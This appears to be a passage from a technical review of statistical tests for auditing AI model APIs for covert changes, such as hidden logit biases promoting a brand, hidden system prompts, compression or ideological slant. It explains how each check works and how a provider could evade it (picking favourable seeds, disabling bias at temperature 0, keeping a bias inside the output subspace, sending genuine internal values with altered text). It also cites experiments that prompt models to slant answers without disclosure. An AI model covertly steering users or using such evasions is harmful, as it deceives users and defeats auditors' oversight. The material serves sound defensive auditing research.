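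3. Calculate the share of reference answers that score lower than the service's answer to the same prompt. If $a_i$ reference answers to prompt $i$ score lower and $b_i$ score the same, the result is

$$r_i = \frac{a_i + U_i b_i}{m}$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

4. Sort the $n$ values from smallest to largest and compare the $i$th one, $r_{(i)}$, with an evenly spaced target, $t_i = (i - 0.5)/n$. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared differences, plus a small constant:

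$$\omega^2 = \sum_i \left(r_{(i)} - t_i\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

A large $\omega^2$ leads to rejection.

Under the null hypothesis, the service's answer is one more draw from the reference distribution, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 answers to the same prompt. The values of $r_i$ should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. If the service tends to choose tokens that the reference copy considers unlikely, too many values will fall near 1.

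Because each $r_i$ compares answers to a single prompt, the auditor can combine very different prompts without knowing how the scores vary between them. A hundred requests to the service can therefore cover a hundred subjects. Zhu and colleagues used real messages from chatbot users, which look like ordinary traffic. The method requires extra computation for the reference copy, which has to generate 10,000 answers per audit.

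They also considered a company that alters a fraction $q$ of its answers, chosen at random. They measured the test's power at different values of $q$ and averaged it over the range from 0 to 1. A test that never detected the alterations below $q = 0.4$ and always detected them above it would average 0.6. A test that ignored the data and rejected 5% of the time would average 0.05.

| Alteration | Rank test, average power | Hamming test, average power |
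|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden system prompts that remove safeguards | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests detected hidden system prompts even when the company altered only a small share of requests. Neither did much better than chance on the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The setup somewhat favours the rank test. Both tests used 100 calls to the service, but Zhu and colleagues gave the Hamming test far fewer reference answers and only 10 prompts, compared with 25 in Gao and colleagues' main experiment.

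For Mistral 7B on Hugging Face, a live service, the Hamming test rejected in every trial and the rank test in 19%. The tests disagreed because of a formatting difference. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position, so even identical sentences no longer lined up. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the Hamming test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

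Both tests also raised too many false alarms when the reference model ran on a different type of graphics processor. The rank test rejected in 6% to 9% of trials and the Hamming test in 8% to 14%, instead of the nominal 5%. Zhu and colleagues counted a service as different only if the test rejected in more than half of the trials, which protects against these false alarms, but an auditor who runs a single trial doesn't have that protection.

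### Prompts where two tokens nearly tie

Some prompts reveal a change much faster than others. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts on which a model's two most probable first tokens are nearly tied. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking, compares a service's answers with its own earlier ones, so the auditor doesn't need the model's weights.

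Fisher information explains why near-ties are useful. It measures how much one observation tells the auditor, on average, about a small change in some quantity. Let $g$ be the gap between the logits of the two leading tokens. If no other token matters, the first has probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-g/T})$ at temperature $T$, and the Fisher information about $g$ is

$$I(g) = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

At a temperature of 1, the information is 0.25 for a prompt with an exact tie and 0.20 for one with a gap of 1, so the two prompts are almost equally useful. At a temperature of 0.1, the tie gives 25 and the gap of 1 gives only 0.0045. As the temperature approaches zero, the information from a tie grows without limit, while the information from any fixed gap falls to zero because the model picks the leading token nearly every time, even after a small change.

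Lowering the temperature reduces the number of answers needed to detect a logit change. When two tokens are exactly tied, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 2,480 answers to detect a change of 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, it needs about 27, because dividing by the temperature turns the change of 0.1 into an effective change of 1.

Chauvin and colleagues found many prompts that gave different first tokens even at a temperature of 0, although in theory two logits almost never tie exactly. They attribute this to rounding and server variation. In their method, the auditor first sends many short prompts to the service three times each at the lowest temperature, keeps those that produce more than one first token, and samples each of these 50 times. Later, the auditor samples five of them three times each. For each prompt, the auditor calculates half the sum of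 the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. A high average over the five prompts suggests that something has changed.

The comparison covered nine open models, with changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Each method's score was the probability that it would give a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Border Input Tracking scored 0.90 for about $2.20 a year, assuming hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, which is the basis for the claimed thirtyfold saving. Most of the saving comes from using 15 very short prompts per check and only the first token of each answer.

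Chauvin and colleagues also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one on 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a larger model. For most of the others, no such record shows whether the model changed. The trial counted only large shifts that lasted at least four days, so it provides little evidence about smaller ones.

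### What a small fixed bias would do to each test

The table compares the three tests. The last column is inferred from how each statistic works, not measured.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Calls to the service | Changes used in experiments | Likely response to a small fixed bias (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from both sources | 250 | Quantization, fine-tuning, other models, a watermark with δ = 2.5 | Detects it, but needs several times as many answers as counting the promoted word |
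| Rank-based uniformity test | Service's text, reference weights | 100 | Quantization, fine-tuning, other models, hidden system prompts | Shifts on different questions can cancel |
| Border Input Tracking | Earlier answers from the same service, control of temperature | 15 per check, after a longer set-up | Fine-tuning, deleted weights, random noise in weights | Very sensitive if the bias separates two tied tokens, otherwise none |

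As an example of the first row, suppose a 50-token answer names brand A 30% of the time and brand B otherwise, always at the same position, and the other 49 positions vary as much as this one, independently of each other. The Hamming test then adds noise from those 49 positions to the signal from one. With 80% power and $\alpha = 0.05$, it needs about 1,000 answers from each source to detect a bias of 0.5, compared with 217 for counting mentions of brand A. For a bias of 0.1, the two tests need about 28,000 and 5,800 answers, respectively. In real answers, the brand's position varies, which would make the shift harder to find.

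Spreading the audit over 25 such questions makes the Hamming test even less efficient, and detecting a bias of 0.5 then takes more than 4,000 answers in total from each source. The test squares the shift on each question before averaging, so it can't use the fact that all 25 shifts favour the same brand. Counting brand A's mentions keeps the direction of the shifts and combines the evidence from all the questions.

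The rank test can miss a bias towards one brand because the bias shifts scores in opposite directions on different questions. A bias towards brand A raises an answer's score when A is the less likely choice and lowers it when A is already the favourite. If each answer is just a brand name, a bias of 0.5 moves 11.4% of answers to the higher score on questions where A starts at 30%, and 9.4% to the lower score on questions where A starts at 70%. In an even mix of the two, the net shift is about one percentage point. According to Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the required number of prompts grows with the inverse square of the shift, so this mix would need over 100 times as many prompts as questions where A always starts at 30%. The auditor could avoid the cancellation by testing the two kinds of question separately, but would first have to suspect brand A.

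Whether a border input reveals steering depends on which tokens are tied. In Chauvin and colleagues' theory, the sensitivity at low temperature comes from the variance of the logit changes among the tied tokens. Fine-tuning usually changes all logits a little, so it will break almost any tie. A fixed bias toward brand A leaves most logits unchanged. If the tied tokens are "The" and "It", and the company promotes neither, the tie remains. To detect the bias, the auditor would need prompts on which brand A ties with a competitor as the first word of the answer.

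On such a prompt, the method could be extremely sensitive if the software adds the bias before dividing by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a bias of 0.1 towards one of two equally likely tokens raises its probability from 50% to 73%, and a bias of 0.5 raises it to 99%. If the software adds the bias after dividing, lowering the temperature doesn't amplify the effect, and a bias of 0.1 raises the probability only to 52.5%.

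Near-ties are also sensitive to harmless differences. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the gap between two logits differed by about 0.125 between two hardware configurations, enough to move one token in an even tie from 50% to about 78% probability at a temperature of 0.1. Border inputs are therefore better suited to comparing a service with its own earlier outputs than with a reference copy on other machines, but even then a routine hardware upgrade could look like steering.

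## What do log-probabilities and shared random seeds add?

The text-only tests need many answers because each answer reveals only which tokens the service sampled. Log-probabilities, where a service returns them, show the probabilities directly. If the service lets customers set the random seed, an auditor with the model's weights can check individual draws.

Suppose the next token is either brand A, with a probability of 30%, or brand B, with 70%. A bias of 0.1 towards brand A raises its log-probability from −1.204 to −1.135 and lowers brand B's from −0.357 to −0.388. The gap between the two log-probabilities shrinks by exactly the bias, from 0.847 to 0.747. Without numerical noise, one request would reveal the bias. Detecting it by counting mentions takes about 2,870 answers, even when the auditor knows the base rate.

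Noise raises the number of requests needed, but not by much. Yuan and colleagues found a hardware difference of 0.125. If each reading had an independent random error of that size, about ten readings would detect a bias of 0.1 with the same false-positive rate and power as the 2,870 answers. But averaging wouldn't remove a consistent hardware difference.

### Which probabilities does the service report?

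Reading the bias this way works only if the reported log-probabilities include it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for services, such as OpenAI's at the time, that let customers add their own logit bias. The software added the customer's bias before calculating the log-probabilities. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the same order. Neither paper covers a bias that the company adds secretly, which it could do after the calculation.

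Reported log-probabilities can also differ from the served distribution when there is no steering. Chauvin and colleagues, in their work on log-probability tracking, define log-probabilities as the values at a temperature of 1. A service that follows this definition reports the same values whatever temperature it samples at.

An auditor can check the reported probabilities against the service's own answers. If the service reports 30% for brand A but names it in 41% of draws, the reported probabilities don't describe the served distribution. This check doesn't require a reference copy, and it takes as many answers as counting mentions against a known base rate, because the reported 30% serves as that rate. The auditor has to sample at a temperature of 1 and turn off any setting that excludes unlikely tokens, because a different temperature or such a setting could also cause a mismatch.

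An auditor can compare the log-probabilities a company reports with its answers and with a reference copy of the unsteered model. If the company steers, the log-probabilities can't match both, because they disagree with the answers if they leave out the bias and with the reference copy if they include it. The auditor can still miss the bias if the model's weights are secret, the bias has been present since launch and the reported log-probabilities include it, because there is then no unsteered copy to compare against.

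### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues use log-probabilities to detect when a service has changed. The auditor sends the prompt "x" ten times, asks for one token of output each time, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Later, the auditor does the same again. If $\bar a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ in the earlier responses and $\bar b_i$ the average in the later ones, the test statistic is

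$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

where $m$ is the number of different tokens that appeared in any response. When a token is missing from a response, the auditor substitutes the lowest log-probability in that response. A permutation test then provides the p-value.

To measure sensitivity, they built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each of five open models, or 290 in total. Some versions were fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others had some of their weights removed or random noise added to them. The score was again the probability that a method would rate a changed model higher than an unchanged one.

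| Method | Average score | 95% interval | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The claim that the method is 1,000 times cheaper is based on these costs, which assume GPT-4.1 prices. The saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy over the algebra questions, since the two accuracy intervals overlap. The method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning and the removal of one weight in 1,024. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with all three methods, probably because one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

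None of the 290 versions used token reweighting, and the prompt "x" would be a poor choice for detecting it. Almost any prompt will reveal fine-tuning because it usually changes every logit, but a bias towards brand A directly changes only the logits of brand A's tokens. If brand A has a 0.1% chance of following "x" and isn't among the returned tokens, a bias of 0.5 lowers every other log-probability by only 0.0006. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. If a provider shortened answers by changing the bias on the token that ends them, the first token of an answer might not show the change.

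The auditor would have to ask a question to which brand A is a likely answer. Suppose the service returns 20 tokens and brand A has a probability of 30%. A bias of 0.5 raises its log-probability by 0.322 and lowers each of the other 19 by 0.178, so $S$ is about 0.19. That could be well above the noise, but $S$ discards the most useful information, that the other 19 all moved by the same amount. Subtracting their common shift leaves 0.5 for brand A and zero for the others. Fine-tuning or a hidden system prompt would normally move each token by a different amount, so this pattern is also evidence that the company used a token bias.

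Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, some for more than four months. They flagged 37 changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. None has been confirmed. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer their questions, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and far outside its usual range. At this threshold, they would have missed the bias of 0.5 in the example even if they had asked the right question.

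### The subspace check

With log-probabilities for enough tokens, an auditor can look for a bias without knowing which words it promotes. In the last step of its calculation, a language model turns a hidden vector $h$ of $d$ numbers into one logit for each of the $v$ tokens in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying $h$ by a fixed output matrix $W$. The prompt affects $h$ but not $W$. The log-probabilities are therefore

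$$\log p = Wh - c\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $c$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Because $d$ is much smaller than $v$, most lists of $v$ numbers are impossible outputs. The possible ones are combinations of the $d$ columns of $W$ and the vector of ones, so they lie in a subspace of at most $d + 1$ dimensions.

Take a toy model with three tokens and a hidden vector of just one number, and let $W$ be the column $(2, 1, 0)$. When $h = 1$, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. When $h = -0.5$, they are −1, −0.5 and 0. The middle logit is always halfway between the others, so for any prompt

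$$z_1 - 2z_2 + z_3 = 0$$

The same rule holds for the log-probabilities, because subtracting $c$ from all three changes the sum by $-c + 2c - c = 0$. If the company adds 0.5 to the first logit, the sum becomes 0.5 for every prompt. A real model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers has 95,903 independent rules of this kind.

In general, let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace, which leaves any vector inside it unchanged. If the company adds a bias vector $b$, the part of the output outside the subspace is

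$$(I - P)(Wh + b - c\mathbf{1}) = (I - P)b$$

This residual doesn't depend on the prompt, so the auditor can average it over many prompts to reduce noise. It is zero only if $b$ lies inside the subspace, which is unlikely for a list of brand names. When a company promotes a single token, the share of the bias's squared length outside the subspace, averaged over every token in the vocabulary it could promote, is $1 - (d+1)/v$, or about 96% in this example.

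Hidden system prompts and activation steering change $h$ but not $W$, so they produce no residual. Full fine-tuning usually changes $W$ and leaves a residual that varies with the prompt. A constant residual would therefore point to a fixed logit bias. If the company computes the list of promoted tokens from the preceding text, the residual also varies and is harder to distinguish from one left by fine-tuning.

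Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea behind this check on changes to a model's weights, not on a hidden bias. They took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, and tried to reconstruct it as a combination of outputs from various checkpoints. The reconstruction was accurate only with outputs from the same checkpoint, and even the adjacent checkpoints left large residuals. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that if a service's log-probabilities change but stay in the old subspace, the cause is a new hidden prompt or partial fine-tuning. *Unveiling Hidden Model Fingerprints in API-protected LLMs* (2026) uses the same property to identify models, but its purpose is to protect intellectual property.

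### Biases that the subspace check would miss

An auditor without the weights has to learn the subspace from the service's own outputs. If the company has always added the same bias, those outputs already contain it, and the subspace the auditor finds has one extra dimension, which is too small a difference to notice. Carlini and colleagues estimated the size of the hidden vector for six open models and were often off by one even without a bias. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues measured between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions but guessed that the true number was 4,096 and that faulty outputs accounted for the rest. The check therefore requires either the published weights or outputs from before the steering began.

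A company could also choose a bias inside the subspace, which would leave no residual. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) describes a stricter check that could catch this. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length shortly before multiplying by $W$, so the possible outputs lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse within the subspace. Adding such a bias keeps the outputs in the subspace but generally moves them off that surface.

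Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipse check on outputs from four open models and an earlier checkpoint of one of them, adjusting the outputs to pass the simpler subspace check. Each output was closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. They note that modifying a model's outputs breaks the match, but they didn't test a promoted list. The auditor also needs the parameters of the model's final layers. Collecting enough outputs to work these out for GPT-3.5-turbo would cost more than $150,000, and the calculation would be impractical. They suggest that providers could instead give the ellipse to a trusted third party.

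### Access to log-probabilities

Both geometric checks need far more log-probabilities than services normally return. If the hidden vector has 4,096 numbers, a list of 20 values is too short for either check, because some hidden vector will almost always fit those 20 exactly. For the subspace check, the auditor needs values for more than 4,097 possible next tokens after the same prompt.

Customers could once get log-probabilities for tokens outside the returned list by using their own logit bias to push those tokens into it, then subtracting the bias. If each request returns five values, one serves as a reference and the other four can be new, so Finlayson and colleagues calculate that covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt. The same requests also reveal part of the model. Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole output matrix of two older OpenAI models,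 up to an unknown linear transformation, for under $20. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make this extraction harder or more expensive.

Even short lists of log-probabilities are now uncommon. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 of them (23%) returned log-probabilities. Azure and Fireworks AI returned five values, xAI eight and the others 20. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that OpenAI is the only major commercial provider to offer any log-probabilities, and only for a few models. The two accounts disagree about xAI, but by either one an auditor may not have access.

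### Checking each token with a shared seed

An auditor who has the model's weights can check sampled text without log-probabilities from the service if both use the same random seed, which is a number that determines all the random numbers a program generates. Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, uses the shared seed to reproduce the service's choice of token at each position.

Many serving systems choose tokens by Gumbel-max sampling, the same rule that the Gumbel-max watermark uses with a secret key. In the usual form of this rule, the software draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution for each token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then chosen with exactly its softmax probability. With the seed, the auditor can generate the same random numbers and work out which token should have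 been chosen.

In this example at a temperature of 1, the logits again give brand A a probability of 30%:

| | Brand A | Brand B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 0.85 |
| Random number from the seed | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Total without a bias | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Total with a bias of 0.5 towards brand A | 1.40 | 1.15 |

An honest service would write brand B, but the steered one writes brand A. Token-DiFR scores the mismatch by how far brand A's total falls below brand B's in the auditor's calculation, here $1.15 - 0.90 = 0.25$. It caps very large scores and averages them over many tokens. A bias of 0.1 would have raised brand A's total only to 1.00, so the service would still have written brand B and the score would be zero.

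A bias towards brand A can only change a choice from brand B to brand A, so the share of choices it changes equals the increase in brand A's probability. A bias of 0.5 changes 11.4% of choices, and a bias of 0.1 changes 2.1%. If the auditor could reproduce the service's calculations exactly, a single mismatched choice would prove that the service hadn't followed the agreed procedure. The auditor would have an 80% chance of seeing a mismatch within 14 choices at a bias of 0.5, and within 75 at a bias of 0.1. Counting mentions takes 105 answers at the larger bias and 2,870 at the smaller.

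In practice, numerical noise also changes some tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the auditor, so up to 2% may differ without any steering. A bias of 0.1 would change about as many, even at these favourable positions. Token-DiFR's average score ignores the direction of mismatches, but an auditor who suspects steering towards brand A could compare the number in its favour with the number against it, since noise should produce roughly equal numbers of each.

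Their experiments used three open models and 2,000 chat prompts, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The number of tokens needed depended on the change:

- The method detected 4-bit compression of the model almost perfectly within 300 tokens.
- A wrong seed took between about 100 and 500 tokens.
- Storing the model's working memory of the text in an 8-bit format typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.
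- Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 took up to a few thousand tokens when the auditor and provider used matching hardware.

None of these cases was steering, though the closest was a simulated software fault that picked 1% of tokens uniformly at random from the 2 or 32 most likely ones. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score missed the top-two version when the honest comparison data came from several types of hardware. A mild bias towards one brand would change fewer tokens than this fault did in most answers.

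Karvonen and colleagues also compared Token-DiFR with a simpler score, the average log-probability that the auditor's copy assigns to the service's tokens. The average doesn't require a seed, but it needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as compression. They could defeat it by adjusting the compressed model's temperature until the average looked normal. Token-DiFR still detected the compression, because the individual tokens didn't match those expected from the seed.

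Another group of methods checks the model's internal values, which the provider sends along with the text. Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. But it can't detect token reweighting, because the bias is applied after those values are computed. A provider could produce any text it liked, run the unmodified model over it and send the correct internal values.

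### What a seed check requires

Token-DiFR works only when the auditor has the model's weights, knows how the service samples and can set the seed. If the company chooses the seed, it could try two and keep whichever makes the assistant name brand A. The assistant would then name brand A 51% of the time instead of 30%, and every token would still match the chosen seed. To prevent this, the customer should choose the seed, or the company should commit to one before it sees the prompt.

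A test at temperature 0 needs no seed, because the service should always pick the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues recommend this for quick checks of companies that serve open models, but it is much less useful for finding steering. In the example, a bias of 0.5 doesn't close the gap of 0.85 between the two brands, so the service still picks brand B. The company could also turn off the bias whenever a customer sets the temperature to 0.

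### Contrastive decoding

Token-DiFR can show that a service chose unexpected tokens, but it doesn't help an auditor find out what the service leaves out. A December 2025 post on the Rosmine ML Blog, *A new test for if your LLM is subtly manipulating you*, tries to do this with contrastive decoding. The method searches for text $y$ that a trusted model considers much more likely than the suspect model does. In simplified form, it looks for a high value of

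$$\log p_{\text{trusted}}(y) - \log p_{\text{suspect}}(y)$$

while drawing the text from the trusted model so that it stays readable. If the suspect model avoids a subject, text about that subject should score highly.

The blog's experiment used PyTorch and JAX, two competing tools for building machine-learning software. An open model, Qwen3-8B, was fine-tuned with LoRA to answer programming questions with JAX and never with PyTorch, and it used no PyTorch on 50 test questions. The trusted model was a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Its answers used PyTorch 2.85 times as often with contrastive decoding as without it.

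The post doesn't report a false-positive rate, the number of answers behind the 2.85, or a run against an unmodified Qwen3-8B. Ordinary differences between Mistral's and Qwen's models might also have increased the use of PyTorch. The suppression was complete and came from fine-tuning, so the result provides little evidence about a mild logit bias.

With a reference copy of the same model, ordinary differences would mostly disappear and the score would be easier to interpret. Suppose the service lowers PyTorch's logit by 0.5 at a position where the word has a 30% probability. PyTorch then scores 0.37 and every other token −0.13, so the search favours the suppressed word. An auditor could use the search to list suspicious words, then run the score test for known words on fresh answers. Testing the list on the data that produced it would make false alarms much more likely.

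The method is slow and requires log-probabilities from the suspect service. *A new test for if your LLM is subtly manipulating you* reports that OpenAI and Gemini provide them but Anthropic does not. It also warns that the search can reveal only what a service hides in response to the chosen prompt, so the auditor still has to guess which subjects to ask about.

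## How is a slant in meaning tested?

Looking for promoted or suppressed words works best when the steering concentrates on a few words, but a company can spread the bias over many synonyms. Suppose an assistant describes brand A with one adjective per answer, and half the time it uses one of 50 favourable words such as "reliable", "sturdy" or "dependable", each with a probability of 1%. A bias of 0.5 on all 50 words raises the probability of each to only 1.24%, but it raises the share of favourable descriptions from 50% to 62%. An auditor who knows the base rates needs about 11,000 answers to detect the change in one word and about 100 to detect the change in the total share.

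An auditor who had the full list could add up the counts. Otherwise, they have to measure what the answers mean in order to recognise that "sturdy" and "dependable" have the same effect.

### Comparing average embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, usually a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

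Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, use embeddings to look for ideological steering. They adapted Prompt Detective, a test that Levin and colleagues designed to check whether a service uses a particular system prompt. It has four steps:

1. Ask several questions about a topic, each several times, and repeat this at a later date.
2. Convert every answer into a vector.
3. Average all the vectors in each batch and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages.
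4. Run a permutation test, with the shuffling kept within each question. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a similarity at least as low as the real one.

As a toy example, suppose each vector has one number for the subject and one for the stance. If the average vector moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2), the cosine similarity between the two averages is 0.981. A difference this small can still be significant, because answers to the same questions always have much in common.

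Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five open questions for each experiment, and they simulated steering by changing the system prompt. For the religion experiment, the new prompt gave the model one of 20 worldviews, such as Buddhism or atheism. For the conspiracy experiment, it described the model as sympathetic to a controversial story, such as a faked moon landing, and told it to let this influence its answers without saying so. The questions in that experiment were about politics in general and never mentioned the story. The last experiment compared xAI's published system prompt for Grok 4 with a version the researchers edited to favour conservative Christian views. In the control cases, the system prompt stayed the same.

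| Experiment | Model | Steered: detected | Steered: missed | Unsteered: passed | Unsteered: flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 | 1 | 22 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 | 0 | 37 | 1 | 0.99 |
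| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 1 | 37 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4 system prompt | Grok 4 | 37 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 1.00 |

The test flagged 5 of the 196 control cases, which is consistent with its 5% false-positive rate. The high detection rates are harder to apply to mild steering, because the researchers didn't weaken the instructions step by step to find where detection fails. Telling a model to answer as a Buddhist and then asking it about religion is strong steering, which changes its answers a lot. All 37 detections on Grok 4 come from the same edited prompt, so they are weak evidence about other edits.

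The controls also did not include a harmless change to the system prompt, so the experiments show that the test can detect a changed prompt but not that it can distinguish a slant from other changes. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem and cite Levin and colleagues' finding that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger the test. In one of Kröger and Barkett's examples, the neutral answer about abortion is mostly a bulleted list and the slanted one is first-person prose. An embedding could reflect that difference in style regardless of stance. The result can also depend on the choice of embedding model, as Rauba and colleagues found.

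Averaging can also hide steering. Suppose a company makes its assistant argue for stricter regulation of its competitors and against regulation of its own products. If the stance number rises by 0.2 on one question and falls by 0.2 on the other, the overall average stays the same, and collecting more answers won't reveal the change. Calculating the similarity separately for each question solves this problem, but still misses steering that pushes half the answers to a question one way and half the other. The Maximum Mean Discrepancy can detect that with a suitable kernel, because it compares more than the averages.

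If the auditor suspects a particular slant, they can measure it directly. Camargo proposes describing two competing frames, $F^+$ and $F^-$, and scoring each answer $y$ by

$$\cos(E(y), E(F^+)) - \cos(E(y), E(F^-))$$

where $E$ is the embedding model. In his regulation example, where the frames are consumer protection and compliance costs, an answer with similarities of 0.62 and 0.55 scores 0.07. The score has a sign, so small shifts towards the same frame add up across questions, and changes in layout should mostly cancel if they affect both similarities equally. However, an answer that mentions compliance costs only to dismiss them may still be close to the second frame. The auditor should therefore first check the score on answers whose stance people have labelled.

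### Why repeated checks need a different test

Kröger and Barkett intend auditors to repeat their test over time, and note that this creates a multiple-testing problem. If an auditor runs a 5% test on fresh answers every week, an honest service has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Adding each week's answers to a growing sample doesn't solve the problem. The number of brand mentions drifts above and below its expected value by chance, and an auditor who tests after every batch will get a false alarm as soon as it drifts far enough. With ten evenly spaced checks of a growing sample, a two-sided 5% test raises a false alarm about 19% of the time.

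An ordinary p-value is valid only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance, so *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) classes it as invalid for continuous monitoring. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often false alarms occur with a common method for monitoring the language models that companies use to score other models. The method runs a test at the 5% level on the most recent results every time a new one arrives, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

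A sequential test lets the auditor check after every answer. One way to build it is to treat the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Suppose the auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and knows that an unsteered assistant names brand A 30% of the time. Each answer that names brand A multiplies the money by 1.38, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.837. If nobody is steering, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

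$$0.3 \times 1.38 + 0.7 \times 0.837 = 1$$

After one mention, one answer without a mention and another mention, the auditor has $1.59. By Ville's inequality, if every bet is fair or worse, the probability that one dollar ever grows to $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$. The auditor can therefore report steering as soon as the money reaches $20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5% however often they check the total.

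This freedom requires stronger evidence. After 100 answers, the auditor needs 42 mentions to have reached $20, whereas the test with a fixed sample size needs only 39. The multipliers in the example are the ratios of steered to unsteered probabilities for a bias of 0.5. Against a service with that bias, the auditor's money reaches $20 after a little under 110 answers on average. The fixed-size test takes 105 answers and misses the steering a fifth of the time. Against a bias of 0.1, the auditor's money tends to shrink, because the stakes are too high for such a small advantage. An auditor who doesn't know the strength of the bias therefore has to adjust the bets along the way.

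### A behavioural-shift audit

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference, have a small neural network learn how to bet. Their test also works when the auditor doesn't know the base rate. The auditor sends each prompt to both the reference copy and the service, and a scoring program gives each answer a behaviour score between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. If $b$ is the reference copy's score and $b'$ the service's, the auditor's money is multiplied by

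$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The function $\phi$ is the neural network's output, which always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The network trains only on earlier results, so it can't fit the bet to the answer being bet on. The number $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate.

For example, suppose the network has learned that the service's answers are usually more toxic, so it assigns 0.2 to low scores and −0.2 to high ones. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the money is multiplied by 1.4 when the reference copy's answer scores low and the service's scores high. It is multiplied by 0.6 in the opposite case and stays the same when the scores are equal. If the two sources have the same distribution, 1.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, so the bet is fair.

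When $\varepsilon$ is above zero, dividing by $e^\varepsilon$ makes the bet unprofitable on average unless the two distributions differ by more than the tolerated amount. The distance between them is the largest average of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any allowed network could achieve. If the score is yes or no, such as whether an answer recommends brand A, this distance is at most the change in the share of yes answers. An auditor who sets $\varepsilon = 0.03$ to allow for harmless updates would therefore also tolerate a bias of 0.1, which raises a 30% share by only 2.1 percentage points.

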